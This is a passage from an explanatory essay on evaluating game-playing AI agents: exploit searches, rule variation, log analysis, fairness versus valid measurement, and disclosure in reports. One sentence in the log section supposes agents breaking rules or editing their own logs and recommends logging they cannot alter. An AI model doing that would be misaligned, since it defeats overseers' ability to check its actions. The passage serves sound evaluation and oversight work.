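Weak opponents can also hide an effect. If an agent wins 99% of its games at full speed and 95% when slowed, its win rate falls by only 4 percentage points, but it loses five times as often. Stronger opponents would make the difference easier to see.

### Searching for exploits

Ordinary matches rarely expose exploits. A proper search keeps the agent fixed and lets opponents play it many times, study recordings of its games and share what they learn. The opponents can be people or attacking programs like the one that beat KataGo. When they find a promising tactic, other players should try it in new games. If it keeps working for them, its success is probably not due to luck or the discoverer's skill.

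The more effort goes into a search for exploits, the more convincing it is when the search finds nothing. If 50 testers each have an independent 2% chance of finding an exploit, there is still about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that they all miss it. KataGo's users, for example, missed the cyclic attack for years.

### Varying the rules or the map

An investigator can also change the game to find out what the agent has learned. A new map shows whether the agent depends on a memorised route, and a different goal, such as trying to lose, shows whether it can use what it has learned for another purpose. Langosco and colleagues used this method when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

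Random disturbances are another kind of variation. Canaan and colleagues mention *sticky actions*, a technique for old Atari games in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's last command instead of carrying out the new one. Atari games in the inventors' test system ran identically every time, so an agent could win by memorising a sequence of commands without responding to the screen. The inventors wanted to prevent this, not to imitate people. After one unexpected repeat, a memorised sequence no longer fits the game, and the agent has to react to what is happening.

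Everyone plays worse at first when the rules change, so the investigator should give human players the same change and compare how far each side's performance drops. An agent that drops from 90% to 60% has not shown unusually narrow learning if experienced people drop just as far. The new version must also provide the same information as the old one. If the harness has no name for a new object, the agent may fail because the object is missing from its input.

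### Reading the logs

Logs are most useful for explaining a particular mistake. A good log records what the agent received, what it sent back, when it did so and what the game then carried out. Many agents also calculate their chance of winning, which shows whether they noticed that they were in trouble. An investigator can then work through these questions in order:

1. Did the agent receive the relevant facts? If not, the cause may be a faulty interface or an honest limit such as the fog of war.
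2. Did it have time to respond? If not, the agent may have been too slow, or the mistake may have happened earlier.
3. Did the game carry out the command that the agent sent? If not, the fault lies in execution.
4. Could a better choice have been found from the same facts in the same time? If so, this was a reasoning failure.

For the last question, the investigator can give the saved position to an expert who sees only what the agent saw. Hindsight makes mistakes look more obvious than they were, so the expert should not know how the game ended.

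Detecting rule-breaking also requires logging the files the agent opened, the programs it ran and anything it downloaded. The software around the agent should write this log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. A language model's written reasoning can provide clues but cannot replace the log.

### A fair contest or a valid measurement

People who argue about an agent's advantages often have different aims, such as giving the human opponent a fair contest or measuring the quality of the agent's decisions. A measurement is *valid* if the score reflects what the researchers want to measure. A change that helps with one aim can fail to help with the other, or hinder it.

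Pausing the game while a language model thinks lets researchers measure the model's choices better, because slow computers no longer affect the score, but it would be unfair to a person who had to keep playing in real time. Similarly, researchers can compare how well two agents plan by giving both complete lists of visible units. The comparison is sound even though neither agent sees the game as a person does.

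A contest can also be fair without measuring decisions well. Suppose Grok and T1 play with identical speed, vision and accuracy, in a version of the game where the first team to land a shot almost always wins. The match would be fair, but the result would depend mainly on aim. Canaan and colleagues also consider making contests more equal by adding noise to a program's judgement at stressful moments, to imitate human nerves. They reject the idea because it defeats the purpose of building the best possible player. The noise would also hide the judgement that researchers want to measure.

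Showing which team is better also takes more games than deciding a title. Fans accept a best-of-five match as a fair way to decide a title, but a team with a 40% chance of winning each game wins such a match about 32% of the time. Winning one match against T1 would therefore not show that Grok was the better team.

### Speed as a real ability

Some people object to slowing agents down. Canaan and colleagues cite a writer named Huang, who defended AlphaStar against the complaint that it controlled its units too efficiently. Huang thought it was good that the agent had found a strategy that made full use of its strengths, because DeepMind wanted techniques that would help with complex real-world problems. Canaan and colleagues partly agree, noting that some practical problems require a high rate of actions and more information than people could process, and that an agent that can handle both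 would be extremely desirable.

This is a good argument for counting speed as an ability. If a hospital or a power company wants to know which system does a job best, it has no reason to slow any of them down to human reaction speed. It should test each system with the equipment and data that system would have on the job.

But the argument doesn't show why AlphaStar beat MaNa, or whether it would have won at his speed. It also holds only if the advantage carries over to the job. StarCraft gives an agent instant, error-free control of every unit, while a robot's motors take time to move and its sensors make mistakes. An agent that won through perfect control might lose much of its strength outside the game, whereas good judgement about when to attack or retreat might carry over. So a buyer has reason to find out how much of the performance came from control and how much from judgement.

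Human opponents have a separate complaint, which applies even if an agent's reflexes would be valuable elsewhere. After OG lost to OpenAI Five, OG's captain, Johan Sundstein, accepted that "today humans lost". The Sheep Esports article on the challenge also quotes him as saying that being "out-reflexed" again and again didn't sit well with him. He could be right that this made for a poor contest.

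| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Which system gets the best results? | Each system with its normal speed and equipment |
| Does the agent make better decisions than a person? | Equal information and execution, or enough time for both sides to think |
| Was the match fair to the human? | Conditions that players of the game accept beforehand |
| How badly could the agent do? | Opponents who search for exploits |

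Researchers don't have to choose permanently between these views. Canaan and colleagues observe that after an agent reaches a major milestone, later work often makes it less dependent on extremely fast reactions or human expertise. An early win with generous advantages can show that a problem is solvable, but developers shouldn't present it as proof of better judgement.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

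Anyone who publishes a result should say which of these questions it answers and give readers enough detail to check. For a game-playing agent, that means disclosing:

- Every kind of information the agent received, including anything a human player could not see or would have had to look up.
- The spread of its reaction delays, its accuracy, and its peak rates of effective actions during fights. AlphaStar's average APM gave a misleading picture of its speed.
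- How the agents on a team communicated, and which decisions came from rules that people had written.
- The amount of practice, the training data, the computing power for training and for each move, and the cost.
- The exact version of the agent and its harness, with any changes made during the test.
- The opponents' skill, their preparation, and what they knew about the agent.
- The full rules and instructions, including limits on outside code and tools.
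- The results of all games, including abandoned ones and trials left out of the final figures, with margins of error. Abandoned games slightly inflated OpenAI Five's public win rate.
- The exact score in each handicap test, which is missing for GT Sophy's delayed versions, and whether the researchers slowed a finished agent or trained a new one.
- How long people or programs searched for exploits, and the best win rate they achieved.

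Developers should also release replays and logs where they can. Korzekwa could measure AlphaStar's speed in combat only because DeepMind had published the agent's games against MaNa, and those measurements changed the argument about why AlphaStar won.
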